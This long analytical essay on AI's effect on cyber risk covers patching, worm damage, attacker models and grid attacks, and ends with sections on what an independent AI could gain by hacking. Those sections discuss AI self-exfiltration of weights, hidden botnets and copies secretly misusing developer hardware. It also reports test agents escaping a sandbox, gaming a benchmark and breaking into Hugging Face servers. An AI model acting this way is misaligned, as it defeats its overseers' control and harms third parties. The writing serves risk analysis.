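AI could shorten the average time to install a patch and still leave more organisations exposed. Suppose 80 organisations install an urgent patch within 10 days and another 20 take 60 days, for an average of 20 days. If attackers need 70 days to start using the flaw, all 100 organisations patch in time. Now suppose AI helps the 80 fast organisations patch in a single day, changes nothing at the other 20, and lets attackers start after 30 days. The average falls by more than a third, to under 13 days, but the 20 slow organisations are now exposed.

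*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* divides organisations into leading-edge and trailing-edge. Leading-edge organisations treat security as essential and have the staff and authority to change their systems quickly. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite, and developers fixed it before it reached users. Trailing-edge organisations, which include many small firms, hospitals and local governments, depend on old software, employ few security specialists and install patches late.

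UK government figures cited in the paper suggest that slow patching is normal. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and some of those may not have followed it. Only 40% used two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

Even two weeks can be too long. In the PaperCut attacks described earlier, one attacker used hundreds of AI agents, which took control of their first real server in under four hours, according to Cosandal and colleagues. The campaign compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries. A company that planned to install the patch the following week would have been doing better than most, but it could easily have been a victim.

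Slow organisations get some help without doing anything. When Apple improves the iPhone's security or a cloud provider fixes a flaw in its email service, a furniture maker benefits even if it has no security staff. In principle, an urgent iPhone update could reach half of all users within a day or so. AI tools for reviewing code should also spread easily, because most software is written in a fairly small number of programming languages.

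Tools that monitor a company's network or list its machines are harder to roll out widely, because every network is different. Someone has to connect the tools to old systems, investigate their warnings and pay to keep them running. A hospital may also be unable to restart an important system whenever a patch comes out. So a furniture maker's phones and email will probably become safer well before its old stock-control program does.

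### What could close the gap

Marcus Hutchins argues that basic precautions work against both fast and slow attackers. An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop is stuck there if the employee's account can't reach the backups and nobody has left an administrator's password on the machine. This is true whether the intruder is a person working for days or an AI working for minutes. Incomplete patching is also more useful when there are several barriers. If defenders have fixed half the flaws in each of three barriers, an attacker who must get through all three and picks one flaw at random in each has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding.

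The best advice for an organisation with little money is probably to take basic security precautions, since this doesn't require anyone to predict what AI will do next. These precautions can greatly reduce an attacker's chances, but many organisations still haven't taken them. A skilled enough AI can also sometimes get around them, as two models did in AISI's test of a network that followed basic security guidance.

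The forum sceptic thinks people who predict catastrophe tend to forget how much others would do to prevent it. The sceptic expects money to solve much of the problem. Technology companies together worth at least $10 trillion would lose a great deal if AI could defeat ordinary security, so they have a strong incentive to prevent this. If losses became very large, governments and investors would spend enormous sums on defense, and businesses would switch to more secure devices. Attackers would also adopt AI gradually and without much coordination, which would give defenders time to learn.

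That is a strong argument against losses of trillions of dollars a year continuing for long, but a much weaker one against smaller losses. The sceptic could easily imagine AI causing $10 billion to $100 billion of damage a year within a few years, which would be 2% to 20% of the GovAI team's central estimate of current cybercrime losses.

Companies also tend to spend money on security late and in the wrong places. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, trailing-edge companies usually raise their spending sharply only after an attack. If thousands of them did so at once, they would compete for the same scarce specialists. Equifax had spent two years before its breach trying to modernise its security and still hadn't met several important goals, so a bigger budget might not have produced results for years.

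Companies also don't pay for all the harm that their weak security causes. When criminals steal customers' personal details, the customers suffer much of the harm. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, led to panic buying of petrol across the American South. Technology companies will protect the products that make them money, but they have less reason to pay for a local hospital's new computers or a volunteer's time.

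Bruce Schneier told Transformer that he is optimistic about the long run because defenders fix the flaws they find. Software makers who searched each new product before release would also have the first chance to find its flaws, and they could keep the code secret until they finished.

His 2025 essay with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron describes how defenders might get there. AI would first make it easier for researchers to find flaws, then become a routine service that companies run on their own systems. Later, software developers would find and repair flaws automatically before each release. Finally, organisations would use AI to patch the programs they run without waiting for the makers. This last stage would directly address the slowest part of the process, but it raises the question of who is responsible if a patch breaks something. A hospital, for example, might reasonably hesitate to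 let an AI rewrite a scanner's software.

All of this is speculation, as the essay says, and it will take time. The essay also warns that defenders can no longer count on having time to install patches after a flaw becomes public. Schneier's long-run optimism and short-term worry are compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which attackers' opportunities peak before they decline. Nobody knows where that peak is, because the number of remaining flaws is unknown.

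So far, defenders' head start has been shorter than many of them need. Glasswing began in April, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched the newer Mythos 5 at hacking. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by late May probably still had no patch.

At their average rate from May to November, maintainers would take nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if nobody reported new ones. They may speed up, and many of the flaws will turn out to be harmless or already fixed. But maintainers often can't tell which flaws matter until someone checks them, and an attacker with a downloaded model can check them at the same time.

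## Rare attacks far larger than the usual ones

Most of the evidence so far is about common attacks, such as phishing, ransomware and break-ins through newly published flaws. A few attacks have done far more damage, and an organisation can fight off phishing for years without learning how it would cope with one of those.

John Halstead finds the record of even the largest attacks reassuring. He told Transformer that NotPetya, which Russia released in June 2017 to damage Ukraine, may be the costliest cyberattack in history, and that it did about $10 billion of damage. Other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), a set of slides, makes a similar argument by comparing computer disasters with physical ones. The first year of the war in Ukraine did about $100 billion of physical damage, ten times as much as NotPetya. It concludes that cataclysmic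 computer disasters "have not featured and are unlikely to".

The $10 billion figure comes mainly from a study by Crosignani and colleagues, which GovAI reviews in its July 2026 report on worms. Eight companies outside Ukraine reported losses of $1.8 billion, and businesses further along their supply chains lost about $7.3 billion in revenue. The study leaves out Ukrainian companies, although about three-quarters of the infected machines were in Ukraine. It may also count as losses some sales that moved to other companies. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) warns that companies can overstate their losses when revenue only shifts to a rival, while harm to suppliers can go unnoticed. GovAI's second method, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP, gives only $2.6 billion.

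Some published estimates for older worms are much higher, including $65 billion for SoBig (2003) and $67 billion for MyDoom (2004). GovAI rejects them because nobody explained how they were calculated. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead is probably right that NotPetya was the most costly attack, but the damage from most of the other candidates is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

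### What a short record can't rule out

GovAI counts two data-destroying worms between 2009 and 2025 that did at least $1 billion of damage, WannaCry (roughly $1 billion) and NotPetya. Their combined damage averages about $650 million a year over those 17 years. That average is a sensible forecast only if much larger attacks are practically impossible.

Suppose an attack costing $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of seeing none in the 38 years since the Morris worm of 1988 is 0.99^38, or about 68%. The record would most likely look as it does now, yet the expected damage from this one kind of attack would be $1 billion a year, more than the average for both worms. By the rule of thumb given earlier, 38 years without such an attack rule out only a yearly chance above about 8%. Even that overstates the evidence, because in 1988 the internet was too small for anyone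 to do $100 billion of damage to it.

Damage from worms probably has a heavy tail, meaning that a few huge events account for most of the total. In a simple model of such a tail, the chance that an attack does at least *x* damage is proportional to *x*^−α, and a smaller α means that huge attacks are less rare. The table starts from GovAI's two attacks in 17 years and shows how often larger ones would happen:

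| α | $1 billion or more | $10 billion or more | $100 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every 8.5 years | Every 85 years | Every 850 years |
| 0.5 | Every 8.5 years | Every 27 years | Every 85 years |

The two rows differ tenfold on the largest attacks. The chance that at least one of two such attacks would reach $10 billion is 19% if α is 1 and 53% if α is 0.5. The record therefore slightly favours the heavier tail, but two attacks are too few to establish which row is right.

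Ordinary losses also tend to be independent of one another. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, about ten will be broken into in a typical year, and almost never more than 25. Suppose instead that they all run the same program, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone uses a flaw in it against all of them. The average is still ten break-ins a year, but in about 99 years out of 100 there are none, and in the other year all 1,000 companies are hit at once. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) describes growing concern among regulators and banks about simultaneous losses of this kind.

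### How four worms spread and what limited them

The Morris worm got into Unix computers by exploiting flaws in common network programs and guessing passwords. Its author meant it to spread quietly, and it destroyed no files, but it kept reinfecting machines that already had a copy until they had no capacity left for other work. Administrators disconnected their networks, and programmers at several universities worked out fixes within days.

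The SQL Slammer worm (2003) fitted into a single small packet, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. An infected machine didn't have to wait for replies, so it could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The worm reached at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, and its traffic then clogged the networks it needed to spread. Operators blocked that traffic. The worm didn't alter files and existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it.

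In those years, individuals could release worms that reached millions of machines. One person made ILOVEYOU in about two weeks, and it infected around 50 million machines in 2000. According to GovAI, Microsoft responded to such outbreaks with email filters and regular patches. In 2004 it made Windows XP update itself by default, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. This is good evidence for the sceptic's view that defenders adjust, although the adjustment took several years of outbreaks. The list of major worms that GovAI uses has only two from after 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya.

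Both relied on EternalBlue, an exploit for the file-sharing service in older versions of Windows. The NSA had developed it and used it secretly for at least five years. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a patch. North Korea released WannaCry on 12 May. Each infected machine searched its own network and random internet addresses for others to infect. WannaCry had encrypted files on about 230,000 machines within seven hours. Marcus Hutchins then triggered its off switch by registering a web address that the worm checked before doing damage.

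NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers first compromised M.E.Doc, accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian companies used. Once inside a company's network, NotPetya spread with EternalBlue and a second stolen NSA exploit. It also took passwords from the memory of infected machines, so it could enter patched computers. It displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could recover their files by paying.

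Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya didn't spread from one network to another across the internet. It still reached foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, including the shipping company Maersk, which had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine. Maersk came close to losing all its data. One copy of a crucial server survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

Defenders deserve only part of the credit for limiting these outbreaks. The first two worms carried nothing designed to destroy data, WannaCry had a built-in off switch, and NotPetya was designed to spread only within networks that its victims' offices shared.

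### How much damage a better worm could do

Before Hutchins found the off switch, the number of WannaCry infections was doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that rate, it would have grown from 230,000 to about 24 million in another eight hours and passed 400 million after 13. That is roughly the number of computers then running the older versions of Windows. If damage had risen in proportion to infections, the total would have been $210 billion after eight hours and $3.9 trillion after 13.

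GovAI considers these totals too high, for good reasons. A worm slows as it runs out of new machines to infect, and owners have time to disconnect theirs. Damage also isn't proportional to infections, since a company with a tenth of its computers encrypted may already have to close.

Other methods give lower but still very large figures. The Ukrainian minister put NotPetya's cost at 0.5% of the country's GDP, and the same share of world GDP would be $408 billion. GovAI also estimated the cost of replacing 5% of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each. Its report gives the result as $25 billion, but those inputs multiply to $50 billion. In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's modelled a worm that encrypts at least 30 million computers, and its three scenarios cost between $85 billion and $193 billion.

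GovAI estimates that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have done about $100 billion in damage. It treats roughly $150 billion as the limit today, because security has improved. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected, and modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts contacting thousands of others. ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* describes a study in which experts said they would be surprised by a worm that infected 10% of the world's systems and shocked by one that infected a quarter, though they thought both possible. In the scenarios from Lloyd's, the infection reaches less than 4% of systems.

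A loss of $100 billion would be about 0.1% of world GDP, so Halstead's view that such attacks are not world-changing would still hold. But that loss would be ten times the worst on record, and the attackers of 2017 could have caused damage much closer to $100 billion with small changes to their code.

### Why so few attackers can build one

A worm that spreads only when people open an attachment gives defenders time to warn them. The "elite exploits" that GovAI identified as the main bottleneck avoid this delay because they work without any action by the user. To count as elite, an exploit must also give the attacker at least an administrator's powers and work on more than 10 million systems.

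GovAI argues that finding such an exploit is much harder than writing the rest of the worm. NSA analysts reportedly needed almost a year to produce EternalBlue, while software that encrypts a victim's files sells for about $1,000. The 2017 leak was a kind of natural experiment because it made EternalBlue free. Two states released destructive worms within about ten weeks, after eight years without a major worm. An unknown programmer also built EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the stolen NSA tools but carried nothing destructive.

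Elite exploits still seem scarce. In a preliminary count made with the help of a Claude model, GovAI found that attackers used about nine previously unknown ones between 2020 and 2025, five of them in 2025. None came from a low-skilled attacker.

The leak is also evidence that exploits aren't the only obstacle. Anyone could download EternalBlue, yet no criminal gang or lone hacker used it to build a worm as damaging as the two that states built. Even WannaCry was full of errors. Amateurs may instead have run out of time, since most computers would have had the patch within a few months. But an AI that supplied only the exploit might still leave many amateurs unable to build such a worm.

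Reviewers of the report suggested that a worm might not need an elite exploit. It could combine many weaker ones, or use AI to rewrite itself as defenders responded. GovAI didn't model these possibilities, so its estimates cover only part of the danger from worms.

### Attackers who can and attackers who would

GovAI's model divides attackers into five classes. For each, it multiplies the chance that the attackers are capable of launching a destructive worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to in a given year. If *p* is the result for one class, the expected damage from the first major attack in a year is:

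expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The model stops at the first attack because a major worm might lead defenders to improve their security, or inspire imitators. The middle estimates of Halstead and his co-author, Luca Righetti, were:

| Attacker | Can build an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one would attack if able |
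|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | About 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| State with about 100 hackers on the job, such as North Korea | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| State with about 1,000, such as the US, China or Russia | 95% | 100% | 3% |

Almost no attackers are both able to build such a worm and willing to release it. Multiplying across the rows gives a yearly chance of about 2.9% for the strongest states, 1.3% for the next group and less than 0.1% for everyone else, or about 4% in total.

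GovAI then asks what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of lone professionals to build elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Changing the second row to 25% raises the overall chance from about 4% to 6%. If the AI could also do the rest of the work, the overall chance would rise to about 25%. The increase therefore depends largely on whether an AI that writes excellent exploits can also write a good worm, and GovAI thinks it probably could.

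Even the smaller rise is probably an underestimate, because the model treats everyone in a class as equally capable. Respondents to GovAI's survey thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals. A quarter of the lower figure is 2,500 people, and if 8% of those could do the rest of the work, 200 people could launch a worm, though it would take only one. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

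Their own calculation, with a range of values for each factor, puts the added damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Asked directly about 2026, respondents gave these middle answers:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, without better AI | About 12% | About 5% |
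| The same chance if AI supplies elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected yearly damage from all such worms, without better AI | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage if AI supplies elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups expected AI to multiply the danger by about three to five. But their starting estimates of $10 billion to $15 billion in damage a year are at least 15 times the average since 2009, and GovAI itself finds them implausible. The sample was also small, with 13 superforecasters and at most eight experts, whom GovAI chose partly because they were easy to reach.

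Respondents disagreed most about willingness. Halstead and Righetti put it at 4% for teams of ten, while the median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. The median expert said 35% for the strongest states. Using the experts' median answers in the formula gives about a 38% chance of a destructive worm each year, even without better AI. Two such attacks in 17 years suggest that this is too high.

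Respondents to the survey, which ended in January 2026, expected AI to reach this level in about 2030. By July, GovAI already thought it would happen sooner. Mythos Preview had by then built an exploit that took complete control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system, without any action by a user. FreeBSD runs on too few machines for this to count as an elite exploit, but GovAI found it hard to rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet its condition. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's practice networks make that more plausible. They don't prove it, because breaking into a small network is a different task from finding an elite exploit.

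### Why a huge blackout would be harder to cause

By contrast, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week to do $100 billion of damage. It puts this at about 10,000 times the scale of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

A rough check supports that figure. In 2015 Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). If each of them was without power for six hours, they lost about 1.2 million person-hours of electricity in total. A week-long blackout for 100 million people would be 16.8 billion person-hours, about 14,000 times as much.

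The grid report considers two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage important equipment, or they could set off a chain of failures and then keep operators from restoring power. An AI might remove the main difficulty in building a worm by supplying an elite exploit, but neither kind of grid attack has a single difficult step like that. The attackers would need many different skills and would have to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets. They would also have to do new work for each control system, because a grid attack can't spread by copying itself as a worm does.

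An AI that could organise all this for unskilled attackers would probably create worse dangers in other areas first. GovAI therefore thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards. It thinks attacks causing $10 billion in damage might be a better one, since they look much easier.

Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, is similarly sceptical. He finds that blackouts caused by hackers have been milder and easier to repair than people feared, and judges one affecting tens of millions highly improbable. The past record is weak evidence for the second claim. In 2015 Lloyd's described a hypothetical attack that would leave 93 million Americans without power, and put its likelihood at 1 in 200 (Fortune, 2015). If that meant a 0.5% chance each year, there was about a 95% chance of seeing no such attack by 2026. The number of separate targets is a better reason to doubt such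 an attack is likely, because it doesn't depend on the record.

A senior US energy official said in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) that the grid's expansion to supply AI data centres gives attackers more targets, although the US has so far avoided a large-scale breach.

### Attackers who hold back

The strongest states may already be able to cause a blackout on this scale, according to the grid report. If they can, their restraint is helping to prevent one, along with American defenses. A state with long-term access like the Volt Typhoon intruders had can choose when, or whether, to use it.

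States have several reasons to avoid very large attacks. The victim may retaliate. A worm may spread back and harm the country that released it, as NotPetya did when it hit Russian companies. Using an exploit this way also exposes it, and governments usually get more from exploits by spying quietly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes such restraint in its scenario for a large attack on the American grid, in which the attackers want to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain.

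Criminals also limit the scale of their attacks. The gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million machines in 2008, never used it for a major attack because the worm had attracted too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it made arrests after the Colonial Pipeline attack caused a diplomatic dispute. Targeted theft also pays better than indiscriminate damage. WannaCry's ransom accounts received only about $250,000, while North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

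War weakens this restraint. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) reports that the US cut power in Venezuela with a cyberattack on 3 January. The Washington Free Beacon commentary *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* says that Iranian hackers shut down a minor British power plant for several days during the Iran war, causing little damage. Both cases suggest that states will attack electricity supplies when they see an advantage, though neither caused anywhere near $100 billion of damage.

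Restraint also protects less well as the number of capable attackers grows, even if each attacker remains equally restrained. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance per year of deciding to release a destructive worm. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% with five attackers and about 87% with 200.

New attackers might well be more reckless, too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that terrorists and other small groups may fear retaliation less than states do. Several respondents to GovAI's survey said that less skilled attackers would be more likely to cause enormous damage by accident. Safeguards on AI models would mainly stop less skilled attackers, since experts can more easily get around the safeguards or manage without AI. A freely downloadable model removes that protection against the attackers whom threats of retaliation are least likely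 to deter.

### One weakness in many systems

EternalBlue worked on hundreds of millions of computers because they shared one piece of Microsoft's software. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, is shared even more widely. Banks, phone makers and hospitals that share no software may still rely on the same algorithm.

Suppose all the organisations use the same algorithm to check that software updates are genuine. Someone who learned to forge the signatures it checks easily could send each organisation a malicious update that looked real, even if its programmers had made no mistakes. An ordinary patch couldn't repair the algorithm, so every organisation would have to replace it.

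On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how many systems are affected or what an attacker could do to them.

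The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, but it too saw no immediate threat (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). The Financial Times reports that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

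A real weakness in an algorithm may still be impractical to exploit. If breaking the algorithm once took a billion years of computing and now takes a million, mathematicians have learned something important, but criminals still can't break it. Official responses suggest that governments still take the matter seriously. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own moves to the first half of 2027.

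No attacker is known to have used these weaknesses, so they don't appear in any count of attacks or losses. Defenders learned of the weaknesses first, which gives them time to replace the algorithms. How much time is uncertain, because two companies found weaknesses separately, and a third group with a similar model might find some too without telling anyone.

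## What an AI acting on its own could gain by hacking

Some people also conclude from the sceptical argument that an AI pursuing its own ends would gain little by hacking. Crime statistics can't settle this, because they don't show what the AI had before hacking or what else it could have done. A theft is worth much less to an AI that could soon earn the same amount legally.

### What hacking could bring

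Hacking could bring an AI five main kinds of gain, and each has at least a partial substitute:

| Gain | By hacking | Lawfully or by persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Steal funds or extort victims | Sell work or attract investors |
| Computing power | Take over other people's machines | Rent it |
| Information | Copy private files | Read public sources, buy data or ask |
| Lasting access | Keep a hidden way into a system | Become a tool the owner relies on |
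| Influence over people | Threaten or impersonate them using stolen messages | Argue, pay or offer help |

Money is the easiest of these gains to get without hacking. Suppose a copy of an AI costs $1 an hour to run and can sell its work as a programmer for $20 an hour. Sixty copies working around the clock would make about $10 million a year after running costs, and there would be no victim to report them to the police. An AI that can find flaws in other people's software can presumably also write software that people will pay for. But someone has to sign the contracts and own the bank account, and if the AI works for its developer, the developer keeps the money.

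An AI could also get much lasting access lawfully, by doing good work. Companies already give AI agents access to their email and code because the agents are useful. The advantage of hidden access is that owners can't withdraw it until they find it.

Private information is harder to get without hacking. Honest work wouldn't entitle an AI to a rival company's secrets or to the keys that protect a bank's systems. The AI might still persuade an employee to hand them over, but if it lied about who it was, that would be phishing.

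### Could a million home devices run a frontier model?

Developers of the best closed models generally don't publish how large those models are. If a frontier model has a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and each takes up half a byte after compression, the model needs 500 gigabytes (GB) of memory. This seems a reasonable size for a capable model. According to a reader's comment under Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers, which have 512 GB between them.

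Home devices range from routers with almost no memory to gaming computers with plenty. If malicious software could use 2 GB of memory on each without the owner noticing, 250 devices could together hold one copy of the model, and a million could hold 4,000 copies.

The network is a bigger problem than memory. The 250 devices have to work in order to write each token, each sending its result to the next. If every handover takes 40 milliseconds, one token takes 10 seconds and a 500-token reply takes 83 minutes. A data center that writes 50 tokens a second would finish the reply in 10 seconds. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its practice network. Even if the model wrote only 1% of them and read the rest instantly, an attempt that used the full allowance would take the botnet 116 days.

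Home devices also go offline. If each has a 1% chance of disconnecting in a given hour, the chance that all 250 stay connected through that hour is about 8%. The AI could store each piece of the model on three devices, but the botnet would then hold only about 1,300 copies.

The botnet does better when slow replies are acceptable, because each copy could handle 250 conversations at once, with a different one on each device. If no devices were kept as spares, 4,000 copies would write about 100,000 tokens a second in total, though the real figure would probably be lower because each conversation also takes up memory. If a data-center chip writes 1,000 tokens a second when serving many users at once, a hundred chips would match the whole botnet and deliver each reply hundreds of times sooner.

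So a million home devices could run a frontier model, but very badly. In 2012, a forum participant doubted that an AI would gain much computing power by hacking random computers, and was largely right when it comes to running a frontier model. An AI could still use a botnet to store files or hide where an attack comes from. A device with 2 GB to spare could also run a small model by itself, without waiting for the network.

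### How much computing $10 million buys

The price of renting a data-center chip depends on the type of chip, the length of the contract and how many other customers want it. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for running AI models, cost roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. The table shows what $10 million would buy at that price and at higher ones:

| Price per chip-hour | Hours for $10 million | Chips running for a full year |
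|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 4 million | 457 |
| $5 | 2 million | 228 |
| $10 | 1 million | 114 |

At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, 457 chips could run about 9,000 conversations at once all year, each at 50 tokens a second. An AI could use each conversation as a worker. At the lowest price in the table, the hundred chips that match the botnet would cost $250 an hour, or about $2.2 million a year.

North Korean hackers stole up to $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange, which could buy up to 150 times as many hours of computing as $10 million. One large theft of money could therefore get an AI more computing power than hacking a million home computers.

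### The case for large gains

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI far more capable than people could have several "cognitive superpowers", including hacking. Holden Karnofsky's summary of the list, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes, also includes improving AI, manipulating people, making money, planning and developing weapons.

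On this view, hacking is strategically important because the AI can use it to strengthen its other abilities. For example, it could use stolen computers for research on better AI, and the better AI could find more software flaws to exploit. Counting stolen money or machines would miss most of that gain. But the argument depends on the AI being vastly better than people at many things, so we can't conclude much from it about a model that is only very good at hacking.

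Karnofsky makes a second argument that doesn't need this assumption. He imagines AIs that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and he leaves aside whether they would want to harm anyone. His main point is that training such an AI takes far more computation than running it. In his example, training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations per second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

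The developer could use the computing power that trained the AI to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

These AIs would need servers that people couldn't easily switch off. Karnofsky suggests that human allies might rent servers for them. The AIs might also exploit flaws in their developer's systems to use the hardware for something else while appearing to do their jobs.

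He also considers a world in which people run very few such AIs. One AI could then hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some people and start earning money. To outsiders, the operation might look like a group of investors renting servers for trading.

Little of this growth would come directly from theft. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it can run four of Karnofsky's copies, so 300 million copies need 75 million chips. At $2.50 an hour each, those chips would cost about $1.6 trillion a year, far more than any theft on record has brought in. The AI would have to control its developer's hardware or grow for a long time.

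A small early theft can matter a lot to an AI, even if hacking accounts for only a small part of its eventual resources. Suppose an AI steals $10,000 of computing time and then doubles its resources every month through legal work. After ten months it has over $10 million, and without the theft it might never have started. The doubling rate is invented, and an AI that found a willing human partner wouldn't need the theft.

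Karnofsky's case also depends on the copies working together against people. He assumes that they would, and mentions only briefly how they might communicate.

### What makes the gains hard to keep

Other attackers want many of the machines an AI would want. Criminals have already taken over a lot of poorly protected home devices, and some malware removes competing malware from the devices it infects. An AI that wanted a botnet would have to compete for those devices or find machines that criminals can't get into. Competition matters less if the AI wants something that criminals have no use for.

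Owners and security companies also look for intruders. If an AI has hacked 100 machines and has a 5% chance of being found on each one every day, it could expect to keep about 21 of them after 30 days, provided each discovery is independent. But if defenders learn to recognise its software on one machine, they can search for it on all the others, and the AI might lose them all within hours.

Stolen money is hard to spend, and banks can often take it back. Cryptocurrency payments are usually final, but they stay on a public ledger, and an exchange may refuse to handle coins it recognises as stolen. An AI would probably need false identities or human accomplices, who would take a share and might reveal the theft. If it lost half of a $10 million theft to these problems, it could rent 2 million chip-hours at $2.50 each instead of 4 million.

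The scarcity of data-center chips also limits what an AI could gain. Their owners meter customers' use, so stolen computing time is likely to appear on someone's bill. A model spread over home devices is harder to remove than one in a data center, which the owner can switch off, but it is also much slower, taking more than an hour to write a short reply.

To run more copies of itself outside its developer's control, an AI would also need its weights, the file that contains its parameters. The developer has strong reasons to guard this file, and the AI couldn't buy it. Copying a 500 GB file at 100 megabits a second would take about 11 hours, which would give the developer some time to notice. The AI could download an open-weight model instead, but that model might not share its goals.

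These obstacles support the sceptic's doubts about money and computing power. They are less of a problem for an AI that wants information, because it can use a stolen document immediately, without laundering it.

### Why criminals are a poor guide to such an AI

Most criminals attack only where they expect to profit. An AI that wanted a particular file could spend thousands of dollars to get it, even if it would never earn the money back. Organisations that criminals leave alone because robbing them is unprofitable would not be safe from this AI.

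Average success rates are also less useful for judging an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt on a system has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. An observer might record 299 failures and one break-in and conclude that the defenses work well, even though one break-in was all the AI needed. The 95% figure holds only if the attempts differ from one another.

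Many copies of an AI can try different approaches and share what they learn. If one finds a working password, the others can use it straight away. Criminals share tools too, but they also compete, cheat and sometimes inform on one another. Copies of the same model may have fewer conflicts, although copies with different tasks may have different goals.

An AI that needs to hack one particular target is also at a disadvantage. A criminal who meets strong defenses can move on to an easier victim, but an AI that needs a file from a major cloud provider has to get past some of the best security in the world. The average success rate of attacks on ordinary companies would overstate the AI's chances.

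### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models with some of their safeguards switched off. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some of those 198 may be impossible. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

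The agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into some of its systems.

At first, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had got them. OpenAI later agreed that some of them continued because of this belief. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their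 scores.

The agents gained a lot of access along the way. OpenAI's technical report says they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied credentials and private test data. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents also used other people's accounts on four outside services, one for storage and another to relay traffic.

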